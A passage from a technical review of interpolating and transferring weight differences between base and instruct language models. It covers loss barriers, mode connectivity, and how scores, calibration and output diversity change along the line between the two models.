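If post-training is a list of numbers that someone can add to a base model, they can also try adding it to a different one. Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Param∆*. When a developer releases a new base model, θ′_base, the old weight difference gives a rough instruct version of it for free:

θ′_instruct ≈ θ′_base + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

Adding the weight difference between the instruct and base versions of Llama 3 70B to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B produced a model that reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B instruct model.

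Further training often helps an instruct model little or damages it. *Shadow-FT* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the base model on the new task and adds the resulting change in weights to the instruct model. This worked better than training the instruct model directly.

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, transferred another kind of weight change between models, the change produced by distillation. In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. Training a separate student for every post-trained version of a model is expensive, so their method, ADAPT, trains only one. They made a student by removing every other layer from the Qwen3 4B base model, trained it on a billion tokens, and subtracted its starting weights from its final ones. They then removed layers from a post-trained Qwen3 model in the same way and, instead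 of training this second student, added the difference to its weights.

On mathematics tests, the Qwen3 models built this way did about as well as models that Zhou and colleagues distilled separately. Results were weaker for some other families. To find out why, they compared the borrowed change with the change that each student underwent when it had its own distillation:

| Post-trained model | Cosine similarity between the two changes |
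|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 14B (thinking optional) | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.30 |

The borrowed change worked reliably where the similarity was high, less reliably for the thinking models, and worst for Llama. The two changes had nearly the same length in every case, so they differed in direction. Only one Llama model was at the low end, so this suggests when transfer works but doesn't establish a rule. The trouble with the thinking models was also partly superficial, because they produced malformed versions of the markers that end their reasoning, and one of the tests checks only the text after the marker.

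It is rather surprising that any of this works, given how many weights multiply one another in a deep network. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, suggest that it works because the changes are small. For a small enough Δ, any smooth property f of the model responds almost linearly:

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · Δ

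The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes as each weight changes. If the gradient is nearly the same throughout a neighbourhood, a given change has nearly the same effect from any starting point in it, and half the change has about half the effect. Interpolation and transfer would then work for the same reason. This argument doesn't establish how small Δ has to be, so the only way to know whether a given Δ is small enough is to measure the loss along the line.

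### The loss barrier

For two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, the loss barrier is the highest loss on the line between them minus the average of the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

Suppose two language models have losses of 2.00 and 2.04 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms) on the same text, and the worst model between them, at λ = 0.5, has a loss of 2.32. The average of the first two losses is 2.02, so the barrier is 2.32 − 2.02 = 0.30 nats. A model whose loss is 0.30 nats higher gives the correct next token about 74% as much probability, as a geometric average. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

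In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this measure, with error rates in place of losses, to find how early in training the outcome is determined. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images in different random orders. They then measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the two final sets of weights.

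When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, all but the smallest network failed the test. Error at points between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing, even though each copy worked well by itself. Copies made a little later did connect, with a barrier below two percentage points counted as no barrier. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, needed 3% of its training before the split, and the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. Later copies also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result, so they repeated the test on two of the networks with full-length training after the split and found the same barriers.

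A model that has finished pretraining is far past that point, so two fine-tuned versions of it should connect. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that they do, at least for images. They took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new image sets, including chest X-rays and sketches. There was no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks. When they trained from random weights instead, barriers appeared, even if both runs began with the same weights.

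Neyshabur and colleagues describe the fine-tuned networks as sharing a basin, a region of low loss in which straight lines between points also have low loss. On one set of photographs, two fine-tuned networks were also much closer together (193 units apart) than two trained from scratch (815 units).

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with text in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on the same data in different orders were connected. Models trained on non-overlapping halves of the dataset were also connected, so the connection can't depend on both models having memorised the same examples.

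They also pretrained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned copies from several points during pretraining. By 6,250 steps, which took about 5% as much computation as pretraining the original BERT model, the drop in scores between the fine-tuned copies had disappeared. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor in connectivity between language models.

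### Fine-tuned models that do not connect

A shared starting point isn't always enough for linear mode connectivity. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that others had fine-tuned on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the data and in the random starting weights of a newly added output layer. All did similarly well on ordinary test questions, but some had learned a shortcut. If two sentences contained the same words, these models tended to answer that the second followed from the first, such as "the dog was scared by the cat" from "the dog scared the cat".

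To test whether reliance on the shortcut was related to geometry, Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that relied on it most with the five that relied on it least. Straight lines between models in the same group had little or no loss barrier, while those between groups had large ones. These barriers appeared in the loss on the ordinary test questions, where both groups did well. The same kind of split appeared in two other tasks, detecting paraphrases and judging grammar. Longer training did not generally bring the groups together, since models well inside a group moved further into it.

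This is good evidence that models fine-tuned from the same model don't all lie in one basin. Its relevance to instruct models is less clear. BERT needed a new output layer with random weights, which gave the runs a way to diverge from the start, whereas instruction tuning starts with the base model's existing output layer. BERT is also tiny by current standards.

More importantly, Juneja and colleagues tested lines between two fine-tuned models, as did Frankle, Neyshabur and Qin, whereas the line from base to instruct joins a model to one trained from it. Two fine-tuned models can have a barrier between them even if there is none between either model and the pretrained model they came from. The result from Juneja and colleagues is therefore a more direct warning for developers who average several post-trained models, as the Olmo 3 team did with its two fine-tuning runs, than for someone who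 interpolates between base and instruct.

Differences in training length and method seem to affect connectivity less than one might expect. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between specialist models tuned with LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a product of two thin matrices. The barriers grew during training but stayed below 0.35, even for heavily overfitted models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two ways of training a language model to earn rewards: GRPO, a reinforcement learning method like Olmo 3's, and evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score well. Accuracy along the line between the two resulting models stayed close to the chord or above it on every task.

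### Endpoints that are good at different things

The barrier formula doesn't suit base and instruct models very well. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) states that the two endpoints should have about the same loss, a condition that other papers often leave out. Two training runs on the same data satisfy this condition, but a base model and an instruct model generally don't, because the base model is better at predicting web pages and the instruct model is better at predicting an assistant's replies.

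Suppose that on some web text the base model has a loss of 2.00 and the instruct model 2.40, and that the loss rises in a straight line from one to the other. The loss never exceeds the instruct model's, but the formula still gives a barrier of 0.20, because the highest loss is 2.40 and the average of the endpoints is 2.20. This barrier is just half the gap between the endpoints, and it is located at the instruct model itself.

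The obvious repair is to compare each point with the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses:

bulge = max over λ of [L(θ(λ)) − ((1 − λ)L(θ_base) + λL(θ_instruct))]

In the example, the bulge is zero. If the loss at λ = 0.5 were 2.25 instead of 2.20, the bulge would be at least 0.05, while the other formula would still give 0.20. Juneja and colleagues and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) both take the bulge formula from earlier work by Entezari and colleagues. Both formulas are in current use under the same name. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) measures from the chord and Kiss and colleagues measure from the average, so barrier heights from different papers aren't always comparable. The two formulas agree when the endpoints have equal losses.

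The answer also depends on the text used to measure the loss. On chat transcripts, the instruct model would have the lower loss and the whole curve would tilt the other way. A claim that the base and instruct models are connected therefore has to name a dataset, and it means that the loss on that dataset does not rise above the chord.

In an early experiment of this kind, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of T5 on MNLI and another on ANLI, a collection of harder questions of the same type, and tested the models in between on both datasets. From the MNLI model to the ANLI model, the MNLI score fell and the ANLI score rose, both almost steadily. Neither score dipped well below the lower of its two endpoints. The large loss that a plain barrier test on MNLI would have shown was the difference between the two models' MNLI scores, spread along the line between them.

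They also looked at which training examples the models got wrong as they moved away from the MNLI endpoint. The models first got wrong the examples they had been unsure of during training, and only later the easy ones. Once they got an example wrong, they seldom got it right again. If base and instruct models behave the same way, the knowledge most at risk a short distance from the base model is what that model was least sure of.

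### The loss between base and instruct models

Zhou and colleagues directly measured the loss at points between current base models and their post-trained versions. They mainly studied Qwen3 4B and its instruct and thinking variants, with further experiments on Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1. On the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other text, the loss rose towards the post-trained end, with no sharp barrier on the way. They attribute the rise to the test text, which resembles pretraining data much more than conversation.

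They then measured the loss on post-training data, using mathematics problems from a collection published by Nvidia, once with written-out reasoning in the answers and once without. The curves were smooth there too, but shaped differently from those on the Pile. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the mismatch described above, in which base, instruct and thinking models each have lower loss on different kinds of text. The curves were also smooth for the distilled students, which have only about half the layers of the models they came from. Accuracy on generated answers also changed smoothly.

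A smooth curve can still rise well above the straight line between its endpoints, so showing that a curve is smooth does not show that it has no bulge. Zhou and colleagues present their results as curves and do not calculate how far any of them departs from that line. Their evidence rules out the kind of collapse that Frankle and colleagues saw between networks trained from random weights, but not a moderate rise.

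Wang's measurements limit how far the loss on ordinary text could have risen above the chord. On Wikipedia passages, the loss rose steadily from the base end of the line to the instruction-tuned end in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. Because the loss stayed between its endpoint values, it could not have been more than 0.09 nats above the chord at the points tested in any of these models. A rise of 0.09 nats would reduce the probability of the correct token by only about 9%.

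Wang also moved one block at a time, leaving the others at their instruct values. Across the 120 blocks in these four models, moving a single block raised the loss by at most about 0.006 nats, and moving the median block didn't raise it.

The result calls for caution because the sample was small, at about 12,000 tokens, and contained no instructions or conversations. The paper is also inconsistent, since its conclusion leaves this measurement to future work. Wang describes mixing all the transformer blocks, which would leave out the input layer that turns tokens into numbers and the output layer that turns numbers back into tokens. At λ = 0, the result would then be a base model with an instruct model's input and output layers.

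That last detail may explain the one instruct model in the study that failed. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has the largest weight difference of the eight pairs, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats towards the base end. Swapping in only the base model's final block raised it by about 2.8 nats, while swapping nearly any other block made no difference. An intact base model would not predict Wikipedia that much worse than its instruct version, so more likely the final block no longer fits the layer after it. It is still unclear whether there is a barrier between the model's true base and instruct versions.

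Much more training can apparently break the connection. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from the Qwen2.5 base models and had extra pretraining on code or mathematics. Their cosine similarity to the base fell to about 0.5–0.75, and the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats on the line between the 1.5B versions and their base. The concern about mismatched layers applies here too, but individual blocks failed throughout the Coder model, not only at the first and last blocks.

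### Models with no shared starting point

Two separately pretrained models normally aren't linearly connected, even if they have the same architecture and learn the same things. The usual reason is that a network can store the same function in many arrangements of weights.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Hidden unit 1 copies x₁, hidden unit 2 copies x₂, and the output is 3 times unit 1 minus 3 times unit 2. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, along with their output weights, so unit 1 copies x₂ and unit 2 copies x₁. Both networks compute 3x₁ − 3x₂. Halfway between them, each hidden unit holds the average of x₁ and x₂, and each output weight is the average of 3 and −3, which is zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

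Training from random weights doesn't determine which hidden unit takes which role, so separate runs almost always arrange their units differently. An instruct model inherits its arrangement from the base model. To test how much this matters, Wang shuffled the hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5 1.5B base. The block still computed the same function, up to rounding, but the cosine similarity between its shuffled layers and the instruct model's corresponding layers fell from 1.000 to 0.002.

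Interpolating between separately trained models requires first reordering the units of one to match the other. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this for image classifiers and claims to be the first to connect large networks trained independently on difficult data. However, it needed unusually wide networks, and transformers are harder to match because they can be rearranged in many more ways than by reordering units. For instance, one can rotate the numbers that pass between all the layers, as long as every layer that reads or writes them rotates too.

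Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, handle many of these symmetries together. They start by matching the weights of two models as closely as possible, without looking at the loss. Then they adjust the rotations and similar transformations in both models by gradient descent, so as to lower the loss of the models in between. Neither endpoint's behaviour changes at any stage. These are the barriers on Wikipedia text between independently trained Pythia models, an open family built for research:

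| Model size | No alignment | Matching the weights only | Learned alignment of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 nats means that the worst model on the line gives the correct token about one-hundredth of the probability that the endpoints do. Matching the weights hardly lowers the barrier, and slightly raises it for the two larger models. Learning the alignment removes about 95% of the barrier at 1B. With learned alignment, the barrier also stayed low for Pythia 6.9B but was much higher for the similar-sized OLMo 7B, which Li and Shen think may reflect differences in data, initialization or training.

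The best result for the 1B models, 0.23, is still larger than any value possible between the endpoints of Wang's four well-connected pairs, and reaching it took an optimizer working directly on the loss along the line. Base and instruct models need no alignment. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) note in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that researchers usually see linear connectivity only when models share the early part of their training or when their symmetries have been aligned. A base model and its instruct version are an extreme case of the first, because the instruct model shares all of the base model's training.

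When neither condition holds, a curved path of low loss often still exists. Qin and colleagues found one between T5 models tuned with adapters (small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network), even though scores dropped sharply along the straight line between them. But finding a curved path takes training, which straight-line interpolation avoids.

### Low loss and behaviour

Models can behave differently even when the loss is low along the whole line between them. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then had the models in between continue a set of prompts. The text was about equally predictable to a larger version of GPT-2 all along the line, and its grammar didn't get worse. But as the weights moved from the negative model to the positive one, words of praise became steadily more likely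 after "The movie was", and words of criticism steadily less likely.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a film review have nothing to do with whether its author liked the film. Much of what post-training teaches also affects only a small share of tokens. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on the first few words of its reply, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss on a large body of text. An interpolated model could therefore stop refusing such requests without any visible rise in the loss curve.

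A barrier, by contrast, can reveal a difference that ordinary test scores miss, as it did for the BERT models that had learned a shortcut. The 2026 survey on model merging notes that successful interpolation depends on both the height of the barrier and whether the two models work in similar ways internally.

Standard benchmarks, like the loss, can fail to show whether a model has kept the effects of post-training. Wang replaced all 28 transformer blocks of the Qwen2.5 7B instruct model with those of the base model, which removed nearly everything post-training had done, yet the MMLU score rose from 72.9 to 74.1. Judged by MMLU alone, the instruct model would seem intact, so choosing a value of λ also requires tests that a base model fails.

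## How test scores change along the line

Researchers have run the same tests on models at several values of λ for about 25 pairs of base and instruct models. Scores on knowledge and short-answer tests often peak between the two endpoints, while instruction-following scores are usually highest at or near the instruct end.

### Weakening instruction tuning

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, came to the method while trying to teach instruct models new facts without damaging their ability to follow instructions. They trained the base model on plain news articles, which contain no questions or answers, and then added the weight difference Δ back. Adding both the change from this training and Δ at half strength gave good results across models and tests. They called this scaling down "partial adaptation".

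The Llama 3 8B model that Fleshman and Van Durme made this way also did better on Natural Questions, a set of general questions unrelated to the articles, scoring 52 against 46 for Meta's instruct model. They suspected that weakening the instruction tuning had brought back knowledge from pretraining. To check, they mixed the base and instruct models without any new training, and again a mix with λ below 1 scored higher than the instruct model.

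This is weak evidence about knowledge. The score gives partial credit to replies that contain only some of the reference answer's words. When only replies containing the whole answer were counted, the model trained on news articles and Meta's instruct model tied at 34%. The base model's partial-credit score was only 10, probably because it received no worked examples, so the test did not measure how much it knew.

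### Few-shot tasks and chat quality

İrsoy and colleagues extended the experiment to 18 pairs from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. For each pair, they tested nine models, with λ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, on 21 standard language tasks. The tasks include trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and sorting financial headlines, and every prompt contained 1 to 20 worked examples.

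In all 18 pairs, the best average score came from a model below λ = 1. In 17 of them, that model beat both endpoints. Here are eight of the pairs, with the change in chat quality that came with the best few-shot score:

| Pair | Base | Instruct | Best score | λ of best score | Change in chat win rate from instruct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
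| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 0.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not tested |

The count of 17 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the nine models in each set are interpolated. If λ made no difference and the top score landed at random, an interpolated model would still score highest in about 14 pairs. The size of the gains is better evidence. The best model beat the better endpoint by more than half a point in 15 pairs, and the median lead was about 1.3 points, which is a lot for an average over 21 tasks. Some of that lead is luck, since İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the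 same tests they used to measure the gain.

Every model received the same plain prompts, most ending with "Answer:", and no chat template. Only the weights change along the line, so differences in prompts can't explain the gains. This format may still put instruct models at a disadvantage, because people don't normally use them this way. Several tasks also penalize extra words, so a chatty reply that contains the right answer scores lower than the answer alone. Brevity may therefore explain part of the gain over the instruct models, but it seems a poor explanation for the gain over the base models, which aren't especially chatty.

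The base model did better in nine of the 18 pairs and the instruct model in the other nine, so it isn't clear that instruction tuning hurts performance on these tasks. All the Llama models from version 3.1 onwards improved with instruction tuning, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 got worse. Interpolation helped in both groups.

The last column of the table shows win rates from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's chat replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long replies. Every model that was best at few-shot tasks had a lower win rate than its instruct version, but the size of the drop varies widely. For Llama 3 8B, the best few-shot model scores 3.6 points higher than the instruct version on the few-shot tasks, but its win rate is 15.8 points lower. For Llama 3.3 70B, the few-shot score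 is 1.4 points higher and the win rate is 0.9 points lower.

In the larger models, a λ closer to 1 avoids most of this loss. Llama 2 70B at λ = 0.625 lost at most 1% of the instruct model's win rate and still scored about 64.5 on the few-shot tasks, 3.6 points above the instruct model. Lowering λ to 0.25 added only another 1.4 points and lowered the win rate by 16.6 points. Llama 3 70B was similar, gaining about 3.3 points at λ = 0.625 with almost no loss in chat.

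İrsoy and colleagues suggest that some developers may already get part of the gain from interpolation by averaging checkpoints. Meta averaged several checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3, and interpolation helped that model less than it helped Llama 2.

### Expected calibration error

A model can be right equally often and still become less useful, if its confidence no longer says anything about whether it is right. On a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it chooses. Researchers usually measure how well confidence matches accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

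ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five of its answers and gets three right, so the gap in that group is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It is 50% confident in the other five and gets two right, a gap of 0.1. Each group has half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

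ECE is only useful alongside accuracy, because a poor model can also have a low ECE. A model that is 40% confident in every answer and gets 40% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be right.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Instruction tuning changed accuracy by at most three points in either direction, but ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruct models, which were far too confident in their answers. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90% after instruction tuning, yet Gemma 3 12B, for example, still got only about a third of the questions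 right.

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's calibration worsened much less. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and its accuracy rose by five points. Post-training therefore does not always cause severe overconfidence.

### Accuracy and calibration between the endpoints

Hu and colleagues then tested interpolated models at every tenth of the way from base to instruct. They mostly used spherical interpolation, and two other ways of mixing the weights gave similar results on most tests. These are some of the scores for Gemma 3 12B, where MATH stands for the hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions:

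| λ | MMLU-Pro (%) | ECE on MMLU-Pro | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 0.08 | 23.8 | 20.9 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

At λ = 0.5, a straight line between the two endpoints' MMLU-Pro scores gives their average, 41.1 (from 42.4 and 39.8). The model scored 44.1, which is 3.0 points above that line and higher than both endpoints.

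Calibration, by contrast, was barely better than the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint models' values. At λ = 0.5, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.27, compared with 0.28 on the chord. Going halfway back to the base model removed about half of the calibration error.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the halfway model was also close to the chord, scoring 47.5 against the chord's 48.2. But the endpoints are so far apart on this test that a score on the chord is poor. The halfway model scored about 30 points below the instruct model's 77.1.

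The table below shows the same calculation for all seven models with scores at every λ. Each cell is the distance from the chord at λ = 0.5, in points. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | BBH | GPQA | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.7 | +2.2 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +6.9 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.3 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
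| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −4.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +3.9 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −6.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.2 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −7.1 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +1.5 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −16.7 |

On the three multiple-choice tests, 20 of the 21 results are above the chord, compared with only 4 of the 14 on the two tests where the model has to write a response. Most of the GPQA differences are too small to count individually because the test is noisy, but MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gain of two or three points there is real. At λ = 0.5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23.7 on IFEval, against a chord of 40.4 and an instruct score of 73.0, so half of the weight difference gave only about a quarter of the improvement.

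Hu and colleagues highlight accuracy gains of more than four points over the instruct model, but for Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the instruct model scored lower than the base model on MMLU-Pro. Over the base model, the gains were 1.9 and 2.5 points. Their claim that the benefit grows with model size holds from the small Gemma 3 models to the large ones, but Qwen2.5 3B gained more than Qwen2.5 7B.

Interpolated models can also score below the straight line between the two original models' scores. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that lost 24 to 38 points on tests of finding an answer in a passage after its developers trained it against an AI judge. They then averaged its weights with those of the model it came from, which would have recovered half the loss if scores had followed the straight line. It recovered 66% on an English test but only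 21% to 46% on three tests in Indian languages, an average of 41% across the four. Distillation recovered 84% but required generating data and more training.

### The jump between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1

Many of the scores from Hu and colleagues change gradually up to λ = 0.9 and then abruptly in the last tenth of the line:

| Score | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on GPQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
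| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval (%) | 32.5 | 39.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ECE on MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH (%) | 35.5 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro (%) | 37.7 | 37.8 | 32.8 |

It would be odd for three unrelated model families to behave like this at the same point, although a single network could, since scores need not change evenly with λ. That point is also where the researchers switched from testing models they had mixed themselves to testing models they had downloaded. For Gemma 3 12B, the calibration errors just beyond λ = 1 also continue smoothly from the instruct model's values, not from those at λ = 0.9.

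One possible cause is a difference in prompts. If the instruct models received the chat template and the interpolated models did not, scores would jump even if the weights changed smoothly. Hu and colleagues write that they followed the prompting of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, but they do not mention chat templates, so the cause is unknown.

*MI-Distillation* (2026) reports milder irregularities on the line between an instruct model and a reasoning model, and attributes them to the two models' different prompt formats, chat templates and settings for encoding token positions. So a similar cause is plausible here, but not established.

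Other results also suggest that something besides the weights affected the IFEval scores. Spherical and linear interpolation produce nearly identical models when the endpoints are as similar as base and instruct, and on MMLU-Pro the two interpolated versions of Qwen2.5 7B scored within about 0.2 points of each other at every λ. On IFEval they scored 51.4 and 50.1 at λ = 0.5, but 44.9 and 27.0 at λ = 0.4, and 53.4 and 32.7 at λ = 0.6. Such small differences in the weights are unlikely to explain gaps of about 20 points.

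Every chord ends at the instruct model's score, so if Hu and colleagues tested that model under different conditions, some of the distances in the table above are wrong. Qwen2.5 3B is the clearest case. Its MMLU-Pro score rises steadily to 37.8 at λ = 0.9, then falls to 32.8 for the instruct model. The five-point advantage of interpolation comes entirely from that final drop, so it could be an artefact. The poor IFEval results for Llama 3.1 8B are just as doubtful. Part of the calibration loss may also be an artefact, since Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro at λ = 0.9 was 0.064, almost the same as the base model's 0.059.

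Other results don't depend on the instruct endpoint, because the scores peak and start to fall before reaching it. Gemma 3 12B rises from 42.4 at the base to 44.3 at λ = 0.4, then falls to 41.4 at λ = 0.9. Gemma 3 27B rises from 49.4 to 51.9 and falls to 49.8, and Qwen2.5 7B rises from 43.6 to 45.8 and falls to 45.0. Llama 3.1 8B has no such peak, and its MMLU-Pro score climbs until it equals the instruct model's. Together with the results from İrsoy and colleagues, who kept the few-shot prompts the same at every λ, this is good evidence that some interpolated models beat both endpoints on knowledge tests, usually by one to three points.

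### Whether the trade is zero-sum

Hu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not necessarily zero-sum, because some interpolated models Pareto-dominate the instruct model. These are separate claims, and the paper's tables support the claim about the trade-off much better than the claim of Pareto dominance.

The strict zero-sum claim requires one exchange rate between abilities that balances every gain against a loss. No such rate exists for Gemma 3 12B. Moving from λ = 0.3 down to the base model lowers MMLU-Pro by 1.8 points, MATH by 16 and IFEval by 16, with no gain on these accuracy measures. Moving from λ = 0.9 down to 0.7 raises MMLU-Pro by 1.8 points but lowers IFEval by 21. Different tests on Llama 2 70B lead to the same conclusion, because the first few points of few-shot accuracy come with almost no loss in chat performance and the last 1.4 come with a large one.

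An interpolated model can dominate its instruct model on the two measures that Hu and colleagues emphasise, accuracy and calibration. At λ = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B is both more accurate and better calibrated on MMLU-Pro than the instruct model. But they also ran IFEval, which tests instruction following, and none of their interpolated models, from any family or mixing method, reached its instruct model's score. No interpolated model therefore dominates its instruct model once IFEval is included, and leaving it out is hard to justify because following instructions is the main purpose of instruction tuning.

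At λ = 0.9, the 27B Gemma 3 model equals or beats the instruct model on every accuracy test except IFEval, where it scores 77.6 against 80.6, and its calibration errors are 23% to 29% lower. The 12B model at the same λ has calibration errors about a fifth lower than its instruct version and gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro. It loses less than one point on each of the other four tests, including IFEval, where the loss is five prompts out of 541. Many users would prefer either model to the instruct version.

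The case is much weaker for the other families. At λ = 0.9, Qwen2.5 7B scores 56.8 on IFEval, compared with 71.4 for its instruct version, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 39.2, compared with 73.0. If the jump is an artefact of prompting, these losses will shrink, but so will some of the improvement in calibration.

The base model is easier to beat on accuracy. Gemma 3 12B at λ = 0.5 is more accurate than its base version on all five tests, but it doesn't dominate the base version either, because its calibration is much worse.

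### Variety of outputs

Instruct models are overconfident on multiple-choice tests, and in open-ended writing they similarly tend to give much the same answer each time. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. All the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do. The base model also leaned slightly towards 7, but the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread.

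The models also played hide and seek. Each model picked one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the most likely one. An ideal player would choose each place with equal probability and lose one game in seven, or about 14%. The 70B base model lost 25% of its games, and Meta's instruct version lost 69%.

In a small poetry contest, human judges compared poems from the base model and two post-trained models on four topics. They picked the base model's poem as the most original on every topic, but never as the most pleasant. When asked which poem they preferred, they chose the base model's on only one topic. Preference tuning trains models on this last kind of judgement, which may be why originality suffers. West and Potts used each model's own prompt format, so some of the differences in all three experiments may come from the chat template.

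*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the loss more broadly, in the 7B versions of Olmo 3. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's variety, and the Think model kept 38%.

On a story-writing task, the Think model used more varied words than the base model, but its stories were much more similar to each other. A language model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore makes it easier to get one good story but harder to get sixteen different ones.

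A model's answers to a problem become more alike when it stops making mistakes, so less variety isn't always a loss. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again using only correct answers. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in variety remained, while on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% did.

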